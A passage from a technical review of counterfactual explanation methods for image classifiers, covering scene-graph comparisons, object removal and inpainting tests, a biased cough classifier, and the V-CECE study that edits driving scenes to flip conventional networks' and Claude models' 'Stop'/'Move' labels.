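Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Structure Your Data* that the only "classifier" in this test was the people who had sorted the photographs. The test therefore doesn't measure the biases of a trained model, but it does show how the score behaves when the rule behind the labels is known. The method found the rule, which was whether the person was riding. It also gave importance to helmets, hats and seats, which presumably played no part in the sorting and just tend to appear with riding or not riding. If an unfamiliar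 model had produced the labels, these scores could not have shown whether it responded to the riding, the helmets or both.

### Comparing scenes as graphs

According to Dimitriou and colleagues, the 2023 method loses information by attaching each relation to an object. A photograph of one cyclist can get the same description as a photograph of dozens. If a person sits on a motorbike in a shop while another motorbike stands on the road outside, the description doesn't record which motorbike the person is on.

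Their alternative keeps the whole scene graph, a diagram with a node for each object and an arrow for each relation. The distance between two images is the graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of changing nodes and arrows to turn one diagram into the other. The cost of each change again comes from WordNet.

The exact distance takes a long time to compute because the program must match the objects in one diagram to those in the other. In a graph, unlike a plain list, the edits needed to match two objects also depend on how the objects connected to them are matched. The problem is NP-hard, which means that the time taken by every known exact method grows explosively with the size of the graphs in the worst case. Even 500 images make 124,750 pairs to compare.

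Dimitriou and colleagues train a graph neural network to estimate the distances. The process has four steps:

1. A faster, approximate algorithm calculates the edit distance for about half of the pairs.
2. The network represents each object by a list of numbers, a vector, that reflects the meaning of its name. It combines this vector with those of the connected objects, then averages over all the objects to get one vector for the image.
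3. Training adjusts the network until the squared distance between two images' vectors is close to their edit distance.
4. For a given image, the program picks the image with the most similar vector among those that the classifier put in another class. It then calculates the edits for that one pair.

On a set of 500 Visual Genome images with many relations, calculating every distance took about 3.9 hours, and training the network took only a little less, about 3.3 hours. Once the network was trained, finding a match took a fraction of a second.

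On the same set, the network's top match was the nearest image by edit distance only 24.8 percent of the time, compared with 24.6 percent for the older method. The two methods returned the same image in about three-quarters of cases. The gain was clearer on bird photographs with detailed annotations, where the average edit distance to the matched image fell from 264 to 212. A match that isn't the nearest may still be close, but it can add unnecessary differences to the count.

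Adding up the edits for the pedestrian and driver photographs gave much the same result as before. The additions included a man on a bike and a helmet on a head, and the removals included a seat on a bike. The edits were similar when the researchers produced the graphs a second way, using one program to write a caption and another to analyse it. When they counted objects without their relations, the results made little sense. For example, the edits added wheels, although parked vehicles have wheels too. This supports the claim that relations matter for some distinctions, but people still supplied the labels.

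### What the tests with people measured

Dimitriou and colleagues also tested their explanations on 33 students who knew nothing about bird species. The students first saw a photograph of a bird and two possible matches from another class, and chose the match that seemed closer. They preferred the graph method's choice 48.9 percent of the time and the older method's choice 19.3 percent of the time, and were undecided in the rest. They also preferred the graph method, by 48.4 percent to 26.3 percent, to a method that compares regions of the image using the classifier's internal calculations.

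In the second test, the students learned to tell two unnamed species apart. Seventeen of them studied photographs with the graphs and the edits between them, then sorted new photographs with 93.9 percent accuracy. The other sixteen saw only the graphs and edits and reached 89.3 percent. An earlier study of the region-based method reported 82.1 percent in a similar test.

The second group's result is good evidence that named edits can teach people how two kinds of bird differ. It is weaker evidence for Dimitriou and colleagues' claim that the participants understood the classifier's reasoning, because someone who has learned what the two species look like will sort the photographs well even if the classifier uses different cues, such as the background. The researchers describe a similar problem. If the bedrooms in a collection happened to contain televisions and the kitchens did not, the explanations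 would often mention televisions, but people would ignore them and sort the rooms by common sense.

Ramaswamy and colleagues came closer to testing whether people understood a classifier, because they asked participants to predict its output. Participants were right 64.8 percent of the time on average when given explanations that used eight concepts, and 60.0 percent when given example images, though individual results varied widely in both groups. The concept explanations were weighted lists, not edits, so these figures are not directly comparable with the bird results. They still suggest that people can read an explanation in familiar words and have a poor idea of what a model will do.

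### A cough classifier that responded to sex

The clearest social bias found with this score was in a classifier of cough recordings that had won a competition to detect COVID-19. Its developers had trained it on part of the Coswara collection. Dervakos and colleagues examined it using recordings from another collection, Smarty4covid, which are labelled with each person's sex, symptoms and medical history. They left out facts that nobody could hear in a cough, such as vaccination status.

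The scores of about 0.25 for "female" and −0.25 for "male" mean that, on balance, about a quarter of the matches replaced a man with a woman. The researchers had not expected this and checked the training data. In Coswara, 42 percent of females were positive for COVID-19, compared with 27 percent of males. A classifier trained on these recordings could improve its results by rating female-sounding coughs as more likely to be positive, even though being female is not a symptom of COVID-19.

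This reading depends on the signs in the table, which contradict the paper's text about symptoms. If the minus signs for symptoms are right, the people whose recordings were labelled positive reported fewer symptoms, which would be strange for a COVID-19 detector. If all the signs in the table are reversed, the edits replaced women with men, which would not fit the training data. Most likely, only the signs for symptoms are wrong. When Dimitriou and colleagues repeated the test with their graph method, one of the most common edits was again a change of sex, listed as male to female.

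This finding is stronger than the one about computer rooms, because the researchers found a plausible cause in the training data. The search also prefers matches that need few changes, so it should favor keeping the person's sex the same. But if the women in Smarty4covid were infected more often than the men, even an unbiased classifier would label them positive more often, and "female" could get a positive score. Comparing how often the classifier wrongly labels healthy women and healthy men as positive would help to separate bias from a real difference in infection rates. The later test can't do this, because it used the same classifier and the same collection of recordings. It found another possible pattern, in which edits towards "positive" replaced people in their forties with people in their twenties.

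### From comparing photographs to editing them

Dervakos and colleagues suggested using their results to decide what to test next. For example, after seeing the edit that replaced a forest with a bedroom, a user could collect photographs of wild animals in bedrooms and check whether the classifier labels them as domestic. This test needs no image generator, but such photographs may be hard to find, and they will differ from the originals in more ways than the setting.

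The 2023 paper also mentioned experiments with generative models, which could apply the edits to produce a new image for the classifier. Spanos and colleagues did this in 2025.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on generated images by building the classifier into a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise. The classifier's predictions pass through a layer of named concepts, which then guide the changes to the image. A mask limits these changes to the regions that matter most for the prediction. The earlier studies could examine any classifier from the outside, but this method cannot, because its classifier is part of the generator.

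## Removing, replacing or adding parts of photographs

Comparing existing photographs could not show whether people were the reason for the label "computer room", because the photographs also differed in other ways. A more direct test is to change one part of a photograph, leave the rest alone and run the classifier again.

### Hiding people to test for tennis rackets

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) tested a classifier that gives a separate yes or no for each type of object in a photograph. In COCO photographs showing both people and a tennis racket, covering the people with grey boxes while leaving the racket visible changed the answer for "tennis racket" 63 percent of the time.

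The researchers did the same for every pair of object types and ranked the pairs by how often the answer changed. COCO's 80 object types make 6,320 such pairs, because hiding people to test for rackets is different from hiding rackets to test for people. Nobody has to suspect a particular pair in advance, but a person still has to decide which high-ranking pairs are faults. The ranking counts changes in either direction, so it can also find cues that count against a label. For example, a model might learn that a cat in the picture means there is no tie.

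In one photograph, the model failed to detect the racket when the researchers removed the player, and it still predicted a racket when they removed the racket but kept the player. A heat map of the same photograph had suggested that the model did not rely on the player.

A grey box hides the person, but it also adds a strange object to the picture and might cover part of the racket's handle. Plumb and colleagues therefore also looked at unedited photographs. The model detected 86.6 percent of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2 percent in photographs without them. Rackets may be harder to see in photographs without players, for instance if they are lying in a bag. The grey-box test avoids this problem because it uses the same racket before and after the edit. Since the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence that the model relies on people to detect rackets.

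Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, had earlier removed objects by inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible background. They removed only objects that covered less than 30 percent of the picture, because larger ones would have required the model to generate most of the scene.

Their test removes one object at a time from a photograph and compares the classifier's scores rather than its labels. If a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse, the score for "keyboard" should be higher for every version that has the keyboard than for the version without it. In one photograph, the score was 4.67 without the keyboard and only 1.99 with the keyboard but without the monitors.

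Averaged over all object types, 34 percent of photographs failed this test. For computer mice the figure was above 90 percent, even though the classifier detected mice well by the usual accuracy measure. A photograph fails if even one version's score is out of order, so crowded scenes have more chances to fail. When the researchers used the average score of the versions that still had the object, the overall failure rate fell to 24 percent.

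The same study examined a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. Removing cars substantially changed how well the model outlined the road in 21 percent of cases and the pavement in 22 percent. Most other removals had little effect. Shetty and colleagues took this as a sign that the inpainting was not to blame, since bad patches should have disturbed everything. That rules out a general sensitivity to patches, but the patches could still cause a problem specific to cars, because a car stands on the road and its patch lies where the model has to distinguish road from pavement.

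In unedited photographs, the model outlined roads and pavements less accurately when there were no cars. On a scale where 1 means a perfect outline, it scored 0.86 for roads in photographs with cars and 0.68 in those without. For pavements, it scored 0.67 and 0.40. A version trained on images with objects removed did better on the photographs without cars (0.72 for roads and 0.46 for pavements) and about as well as the original on the others. Some of the gap therefore probably came from reliance on cars. The rest could be because scenes without cars are harder, or because the retraining removed only part of the reliance.

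### How to make a Counterfactual Frequency table

Hinns and Martens turned this kind of test into a general procedure called SCAP, short for Semantic Counterfactuals for Accurate Picture. It has four components:

1. A segmentation program divides the photograph into parts and names each one, such as "river", "person" or "tree".
2. An edit function alters a part by blurring it, changing its colour or inpainting it.
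3. The classifier labels the altered image. Only its output matters, so the procedure works with any classifier.
4. A search decides which parts to edit. It could look for the smallest combination that changes the label, but Hinns and Martens edited one part at a time and kept every edit that worked.

Each label change adds a row to a list of results, with the name of the edited part. The row can also include the part's position, the old and new labels, and the correct label. Counting the rows for each name produces the Counterfactual Frequency table. The extra details allow a count of only some edits, such as those that corrected a mistake. If a photograph produces many rows, the classifier's decision on it is fragile, and Hinns and Martens recommend examining such photographs more closely.

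They also write that these counterfactuals "are always correct", because the classifier did give the edited image a different label. That is true of the label change, but each row also lists a part as the cause, which is correct only if the edit altered that part and nothing else that affected the label.

### Boats on grass

Hinns and Martens applied the procedure to photographs from the "rowing boat" category of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet. A segmentation program found the parts named "river" or "sea", and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 repainted each one with the instruction "grass". Repainting changed the classifier's label for 68.8 percent of the river parts and 71.5 percent of the sea parts; in one photograph, the new label was "tub".

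A classifier that recognises boats partly by the water around them would produce high rates like these, but the rates could also have other causes. Grass might be a cue for another label, or the repainting might damage the edges of the boat. ImageNet's labels also include "canoe" and "speedboat", and since any new label counts, a small disturbance could change the label from one kind of boat to another.

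The test lacked a control in which the generator repainted the water as water. If this had changed the label in 30 percent of cases, repainting alone would account for 30 of the roughly 70 percentage points, and only the other 40 could be due to the switch from water to grass. If it had changed the label in 2 percent of cases, nearly the whole effect would be due to the switch. Repainting the water as sand or tarmac would also have tested whether the missing water or the added grass was responsible.

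These controls are worth having because the generator can damage the image. In the image where it altered the faces of the people in the boat, it also wrote text across the grass. Hinns and Martens say such damage is difficult to detect automatically. The damage was least severe when the part was small and the generator had no written instruction, but in the boat test the generator was given an instruction and often had to repaint large areas of water.

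### What different edits test

The choice of edit determines what a label change can mean.

| Edit | What it tests | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Whether fine detail and texture matter | Some things look much the same when blurred |
| Colour change | Whether the colour matters | The result may look unnatural |
| New texture | Whether the usual surface matters | The object's shape remains as a cue |
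| Inpainting without an instruction | Whether the thing has to be there | The generator may put something similar back |
| Inpainting with an instruction | What happens if one thing replaces another | The new thing may be a cue itself |
| Grey box | Whether anything in the covered area matters | The box is a strange new object |

Hinns and Martens point out that blurring hardly alters snow or still water but greatly alters fur. A low count for snow after blurring might therefore mean the classifier ignores snow, or only that the blurred snow still looked like snow. Because blurring may also leave a watermark visible, they inpainted the watermarks in their horse and zebra photographs but blurred other parts such as trees. Some of the difference between the counts for watermarks and trees may come from the different edits.

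Grey boxes cause another problem when researchers train models on the edited images. Plumb and colleagues note that if every grey box appears in a picture with a tennis racket, the model can learn to associate grey boxes with rackets. They tested their retrained models only on unedited photographs, so a model could not do well by recognising the boxes.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, changed the texture of things without removing them. They used a segmentation program to find a concept, such as grass, and a style-transfer program to make it look like something else, such as snow. They then measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell for each label. When they transformed the grass, the accuracy of VGG16, another standard network, fell by 25 percent on photographs of croquet balls and did not change on photographs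 of collies.

The collies are a partial control, because they show that transformed grass does not always confuse the classifier. But a croquet ball is small, so if the new texture spilled over the edge of the grass, it would spoil a much larger share of a ball than of a dog.

Santurkar and colleagues found similar links between the label "groom" and dresses, between "race car" and roads, and between "tench" and people, since a tench is a fish and anglers often pose with their catch. The choice of texture also mattered. Giving plants a floral texture reduced accuracy on damselflies by 15 percent more than making them snowy did, so how much plants matter to that label can't be summarized in a single number.

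A fall in accuracy is also different from a count of label changes. If an edit makes ten correct labels wrong and ten wrong labels correct, accuracy stays the same although 20 labels have changed.

### Adding a cue

Rulers and dark borders are difficult to remove from medical photographs without leaving traces, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues instead added such artefacts to images of skin lesions. When they placed the same black frame on every image, the number of benign lesions that the classifier called malignant rose from 31 to 228. This increase of 197, out of 884 images, is the 22 percent mentioned earlier. It is a net figure, so more labels may have changed if some switched from malignant to benign. The researchers describe the 884 images as a mixture of benign and malignant lesions. If so, the rate among the benign ones was higher than 22 percent.

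For comparison, they also added rulers, which are common in such photographs, and red circles, which do not occur in the collections they considered. The frames shifted the classifier's output by an average of 31 to 32 percentage points. Rulers shifted it by 1.2 to 2.2 points and red circles by 1.5 to 2.3.

The classifier could not have learned anything about red circles from its training photographs, so their effect indicates how much any foreign mark disturbs it. On average, rulers had no more effect than the circles, which gives little support to the suspicion that rulers were a source of bias. In single images, though, a ruler could shift the output by up to 22 points. The circles are a less suitable comparison for the frames, because a frame alters far more of the picture. A blue frame of the same size would have helped to show whether the classifier had learned to associate black frames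 with malignant lesions or is disturbed by anything that covers the edges.

Adding a cue and removing it can have different effects. A black frame might be enough to turn "benign" into "malignant", while removing the frame from another image changes nothing because the lesion itself looks malignant. The 22 percent figure also describes what happens when every image gets a frame. In ordinary use, the number of decisions that rely on frames would also depend on how many images have one.

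### Effects that leave the label unchanged

Suppose a classifier calls a room a bedroom whenever its score is above 2, and the bed and the wardrobe each add 3 points. With both present, the score is 6. Removing either one leaves 3, so the label stays the same. Removing both leaves 0. A Counterfactual Frequency table based on single edits would show zero for both objects, although together they account for the whole score. Recording the score after each edit would show that each removal halved it.

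Penzel and Denzler edited photographs gradually in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026). They used an image-editing program that follows written instructions and has a setting for how closely to follow them. For example, raising the setting in small steps darkens a dog's fur, and the classifier scores every version. The importance of fur colour for that photograph is the average size of the change in score per step, whether up or down. A statistical test compares the result with 10,000 random reorderings to check whether it could be noise.

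The intermediate steps matter because an effect can reverse. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier whose prediction may shift towards "old" as a young person's brown hair turns grey, then back as the hair becomes platinum blonde. Comparing only the first and last images would miss this.

They tested three classifiers that tell cats from dogs. One had learned from ordinary photographs and the other two from photographs in which fur colour was closely tied to the animal. When they darkened the fur of one light-coloured dog, only the two biased classifiers changed their labels. But the importance of fur colour was almost the same for all three, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. Counting only label changes would have missed the ordinary classifier's reaction. The difference between the biased and ordinary classifiers was clearer across all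 the dark-furred cats in the test set, where importance averaged 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased classifiers and 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

Changing the background also had a statistically significant effect on all three classifiers, but this effect was less than a tenth as large and changed no labels, so it may not be important.

Penzel and Denzler report that their measure was better than heat maps at predicting whether an edit would change the label. For one biased classifier it was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best alternative. This is less impressive than it sounds because the measure uses the classifier's outputs for the edited images, which already show whether the label changed.

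### Do classifiers keep using a cue after its removal?

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, reported that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". They mean cues removed inside the network, so the finding does not undermine methods that delete parts of photographs.

A network processes an image in a series of layers, each of which holds numbers for different positions in the picture. Wang and Lu ran a classifier on a photograph and on a matched version without a certain cue, such as a water background behind a bird. They then ran the original again, replacing the numbers at the cue's position in one layer with those from the version without the cue. This removed much of the cue's effect on the score in early layers but little in later ones, because information about the cue had by then spread to other positions. In 86 to 93 percent of cases, replacing the numbers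 eventually removed no more than a fifth of the effect for at least three layers in a row. This stretch typically began around 60 percent of the way through the network.

Wang and Lu measure the full effect of a cue by leaving it out of the input image and seeing how far the score falls. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict tests that delete a car from a photograph before the classifier receives it, because the car's influence never enters the network if the edit also removes traces such as its shadow. The finding is a problem for tests that erase a cue only at its original position in a late layer. Such a test might show no effect even though the cue mattered.

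Wang and Lu count something as a cue if removing it lowers the score by a set amount, even if the label stays the same, because the remaining evidence may be enough to keep the label. A count of label changes misses cues that lower the score without changing the label. It can therefore understate how much a classifier relies on something, and a low count is weak evidence that a concept doesn't matter. Wang and Lu also discarded images in which the removal failed, changed other things or left obvious traces. The same check would make a Counterfactual Frequency table more reliable.

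### Cues that back each other up

Single edits can miss what a classifier relies on even when scores are recorded. When a car and a pedestrian both block a road, the score may stay the same until both are removed. Detecting this requires editing them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. A photograph with ten parts has 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of one or more parts.

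The same thing can happen with two objects of one type. If a classifier uses people as a cue and a photograph shows two of them, removing one may have no effect. Plumb and colleagues avoided this by hiding all the people at once. Hinns and Martens edited one part at a time, so such a cue could be missing from their tables.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bissoto and others, who covered the lesions in skin images with black boxes and trained a new classifier on what was left. On a scale where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect, it still scored about 73 percent at telling malignant from benign, roughly ten points less than with the lesions visible. The surroundings evidently contain much of the information needed to predict the label, which suggests how much cues can overlap. A classifier that used both the lesion and its surroundings might therefore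 give the same label if either one were removed.

### Parts without a name

A table can count only the parts that the segmentation program names, so the standard program would have missed the watermarks. In one test, Hinns and Martens put everything that this program could not name under "unrecognised", and edits to those parts produced 5.4 percent of the label changes. Such an entry shows that something the program cannot name matters, but a person has to look through the images to find out what it is.

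Other programs accept any word the user types. Hinns and Martens found their watermarks this way, but the program they tried made more mistakes than the standard one, and the user has to think of the word first.

Names can also be wrong or too narrow. The standard program often called zebras horses, so the entry for "horse" in the horse and zebra test included edits to zebras. In the boat photographs, it seldom used a general name for water, so rivers and seas had separate figures. Splitting a concept this way would lower its rank in a longer table.

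Some properties, such as the direction an animal faces, have no outline to cut out and would not appear in a list of parts. Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and gave the pictures to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The pictures matched the correct name best when the animal stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera.

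*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) defines a concept with example pictures instead of a fixed vocabulary. The method divides a photograph into small patches of similar colour and hides random selections of them. For each version, it records the classifier's output and how closely the network's internal activity resembles its activity for the example pictures. It uses these records to estimate how much each patch contributes to the label and how strongly the network associates that patch with the concept. The Concept Dependency Score is the correlation between these two estimates across all patches, multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the network is to the concept in that photograph.

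Shukla calculated the average score for photographs of zebras with three networks. The table gives these results:

| Network | Stripes | Grassland |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| ResNet | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| InceptionNet | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The accompanying text contradicts the table, ranking stripes above grassland for GoogLeNet and ResNet and grassland above stripes for InceptionNet. If the table is right, two of the three networks associate zebras more closely with grassland than with stripes.

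Even then, they might not use the grass to recognise zebras. Shukla acknowledges that the score measures association, not causation. If the same patches of a face are connected with both smiling and skin colour, both concepts get a high score, even if the classifier uses only one. The method hides patches of the photograph, but it never changes the concept while keeping everything else the same. A more direct test would be to replace the grass around the zebras with something else and, as a control, to repaint it as grass.

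## Editing driving scenes until "Stop" becomes "Move"

Hinns and Martens changed one part of a photograph at a time, while Spanos and colleagues keep each edit and add the next until the label changes. They designed their method, V-CECE, to find out whether the concepts people use can explain a classifier's decisions at all and, if so, how few edits it takes to change the label.

The main test uses BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes filmed from inside cars. The labels "Stop" and "Move" describe what the car with the camera should do. The reason to stop could be a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing or a car ahead, so a "Stop" photograph need not contain a stop sign.

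The researchers tested four conventional networks: DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and Swin. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) had tried to explain the same DenseNet-121 classifier. The researchers also tested three vision-language models from Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out some reasoning before it answers. They prompted each Claude model seven times per image to decide whether the car had to stop or move "based on its surroundings", and used the most common answer.

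### How the program edits a photograph

The procedure has six steps:

1. The program looks for the photograph labelled "Move" whose list of objects is closest to the original's. The differences between the two lists become the edit set.
2. It picks one edit from the set, such as "remove car".
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks at the photograph and names what is behind the object, so that the gap can be filled sensibly. For an addition, it names what the new object should stand in front of.
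4. A program called Grounding DINO finds the object from its name, and another called Segment Anything traces its outline. The area to repaint extends a little beyond the object.
5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaints everything in that area.
6. The classifier labels the new image. If the label has changed, the program stops. Otherwise it returns to the second step with the altered image, and it gives up when the edit set runs out.

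The researchers chose not to train Stable Diffusion on the driving photographs. Training would probably have made the edits more realistic, but it could also have taught the generator what usually appears with each label. When asked to remove a car, the generator might then have also introduced other signs of a clear road, and those might have changed the label.

The classifier affects which object is edited next only through the global ranking described below. In the street photograph whose label DenseNet changed only at the sixth edit, the pavement was therefore removed because its removal was next in line, not because DenseNet had responded to it. Spanos and colleagues call the removal of the pavement and the building unnecessary and say it raises "significant doubts" about the network's understanding. But the sixth edit might have changed the label by itself, or only in combination with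 some of the earlier ones. Undoing the edits one at a time and running the classifier again would have shown which were needed.

### Three ways to order the edits

The program stops as soon as the label changes, so the order of the edits determines how many it makes and which ones. The researchers compared three orders.

In the local order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the current photograph with the remaining edits and chooses the most logical next edit. The instruction warns, for example, against adding a blanket to a couch that is on the list for removal. The instruction doesn't mention the classifier or the labels.

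In the global order, the program ranks edits by their importance score across all the images in the source class, so the ranking does not depend on the particular scene. It then goes down the ranking and makes each edit that is possible in the photograph.

The third order combines the two. It uses only the edits proposed for the photograph in question but arranges them by the global ranking.

There was no random order for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much a good order helped, or whether almost any sequence of removals would have changed the label after a few steps.

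### How often the label changed

The success rate is the share of images whose label changed before the edits ran out. The table gives it for each order, followed by the average number of edits.

| Classifier | Success: local | Success: global | Success: combined | Edits: local | Edits: global | Edits: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 88.9% | 85.8% | 84.8% | 4.77 | 5.37 | 5.23 |
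| ConvNeXt | 95.4% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 4.91 | 5.86 | 5.81 |
| EfficientNet | 98.1% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 3.76 | 4.10 | 4.01 |
| Swin | 94.1% | 83.8% | 82.6% | 4.71 | 5.30 | 5.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 3.19 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.6% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 3.10 | 2.65 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 3.03 | 3.47 | 3.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 98.2% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 3.78 | 4.37 | 4.07 |

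On the whole, the Claude models changed their labels after fewer edits, and Spanos and colleagues take this as evidence that these models' concepts are closer to people's. However, in all three orders, EfficientNet needed slightly fewer edits than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. In the local order, it also had a higher success rate than Claude 3 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A low number of edits can also be a bad sign. If a car is waiting at a red light behind another car, removing the car in front should leave the label at "Stop". A classifier that changes its label at once has failed to account for the red light. The thinking mode added between 0.6 and 0.9 edits to the average. The researchers suggest that reasoning in words can interfere with visual tasks, but the model may instead have detected more of the remaining reasons to stop. The averages don't show which explanation is correct.

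### The same method on Visual Genome

The researchers also ran the procedure on everyday scenes from Visual Genome, labeled by type of place, such as "bedroom". The conventional network for these scenes was ResNet18.

| Classifier | Success rate across the three orders | Average edits across the three orders |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 96.4–98.4% | 2.53–2.56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96.6–99.8% | 2.06–2.74 |
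| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.4–98.9% | 2.68–2.96 |

V-CECE makes fewer edits per image than the 12 or so of the older methods, partly because it stops partway through a list of differences that they report in full. Stopping early would also help explain why the number of bedroom edits with a non-zero importance score fell from 121 to 12. Spanos and colleagues describe the shorter list as less noisy. This is plausible, because the list leaves out differences that the classifier never needed, but an arbitrary cut-off would also have shortened it.

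The result for ResNet18 is harder to reconcile with their main conclusion. ResNet18 is a conventional network, yet it changed its label after fewer edits than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every order. If conventional networks generally lacked human concepts, ResNet18 should have needed many more edits, as DenseNet did.

The difference may come from the task. A list of objects helps a lot in telling a bedroom from a kitchen, but whether a car may move depends more on where things are and what state they are in. A parked car and a car blocking the lane would both be listed as "car", and a traffic light is a reason to stop only when it is red.

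### Which objects the program removed most often

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common edits from "Stop" to "Move" removed cars, poles, streetlights and people. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar. For Claude 3 Haiku, the most common edits removed cars, vegetation, poles and people. The conventional networks showed no consistent pattern.

The paper isn't entirely clear about what these lists count. It defines importance by counting the edits that the program proposes after comparing photographs, before it alters any, but elsewhere it describes the common edits as those "required" to change the label. If the lists count proposals, they have the same weakness as the comparisons of unaltered photographs, and if they count edits the program made, they include some that contributed nothing to the label change. When the program follows the global order, it also makes high-ranking edits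 early in many photographs, which would help keep their counts high.

Cars and people are good reasons to stop when they are in the way. In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to annotate 22,924 short clips from BDD100K with possible actions and the reasons for them. Workers could attribute stopping or slowing down to a traffic light, a traffic sign or an obstacle, such as a car, person or rider. Xu and colleagues also point out that drivers pay little attention to parked cars or to pedestrians on the pavement. Since "car" covers both the vehicle ahead and those parked along the kerb, a high count for cars could reflect sound judgement, a bias or both.

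Cars are also very common in these photographs. Xu and colleagues count an average of 9.7 vehicles and 1.2 pedestrians per image in BDD100K. Cars would therefore probably rank first in a raw count even if the classifier responded to them only occasionally, so a conditional label-change rate would be more informative.

Spanos and colleagues single out Claude 3 Haiku's use of vegetation as an inaccurate association. They don't say this about poles or streetlights, although neither is normally a reason to stop and the crowd workers could not choose either as a reason. If using vegetation is a bias, using poles and streetlights seems to be one too, and the classifiers that seemed closest to people would have that bias.

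The apparent bias may come from how the images were edited. Traffic lights and signs are often attached to poles, and the repainted area extends beyond the object, so removing a pole may also remove a red light. The program that finds objects by name might also mistake a traffic light for a streetlight. In either case, the classifier would be right to change its label, but the count would attribute the change to the wrong object. The bias could also be real, since poles and streetlights are common at city junctions, where cars often have to stop, and a model could have learned to associate them with stopping. Removing only poles with nothing attached to them would help distinguish between these explanations.

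**Vegetation.** Roadside trees are not a reason to stop, so the researchers' suspicion is reasonable. How common vegetation is in the photographs doesn't explain the result by itself, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked with the same collection and vegetation was not among its most common removals, though the two models might have put different photographs in the "Stop" class. The edit itself could still be the cause, because trees can fill a large part of a street scene and the generator has to replace them with something. If it tends to add open road, the road may change the label. Replacing the trees with other trees would be a useful control.

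The researchers also write that Claude 3 Haiku needed about one more edit than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their table shows a difference of 0.1 to 0.8 edits, depending on the order.

Spanos and colleagues find no pattern for the conventional networks and conclude that these networks change their labels more or less at random. However, a trained network normally gives the same output for the same image. Two other explanations seem more likely. One is that long sequences of edits dilute the count. If DenseNet's label changes after five edits and only one of them mattered, four of the five counted edits are irrelevant.

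The other is that DenseNet responds to things that V-CECE never edits. Jeanneret and colleagues used a generator that could alter the whole scene. With the same DenseNet, removing red lights and adding motion blur changed "stop" to "move", and adding objects in front of the car changed the label to "stop". *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on explaining decisions in the same driving task, similarly reports that "Stop" could result from green lights fading or the brake lights of cars ahead turning on, along with slight changes to the texture of the road. *OCTET* (Zemni and colleagues, 2023) found that moving a parked car closer or adding a double line to the road changed the decision of a classifier that judges whether a car may go left.

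V-CECE adds, removes or replaces whole objects. None of its reported edits turns a red light green or moves a car to another lane, so DenseNet could respond to traffic lights much as a driver does without this showing up in a count of removed objects. DenseNet may also rely on shortcuts. Motion blur is a likely one, because it shows whether the car is already moving rather than whether it should. Each of these generators tends to change several things at once, so their results are better treated as leads than as proof. Still, they make it hard to argue that human concepts play no part in the network's decisions.

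### What people saw in the edited photographs

The researchers then showed 31 people sequences of edited photographs from all the classifiers and all three orders. Each sequence began with a "Stop" scene. The participants marked the step at which they thought the label should change, or answered "None of the above", and judged whether the image had severe visual flaws.

| Classifier | Edits until the classifier's label changed | Edits until people thought it should change | Images that looked correct |
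|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

The paper's text gives 59.7 percent as the share of DenseNet's images that looked incorrect, but the table gives it as the share that looked correct. The table is right, since the appendix lists the shares of correct images for the three orders as 64.58, 57.89 and 56.67 percent, which average 59.71.

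People surveyed thought that DenseNet's label should have changed about three edits earlier than it did. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was less than one edit. Spanos and colleagues say DenseNet's larger gap may mean that the model and people disagree about the task, but they call the survey an early insight because it was small.

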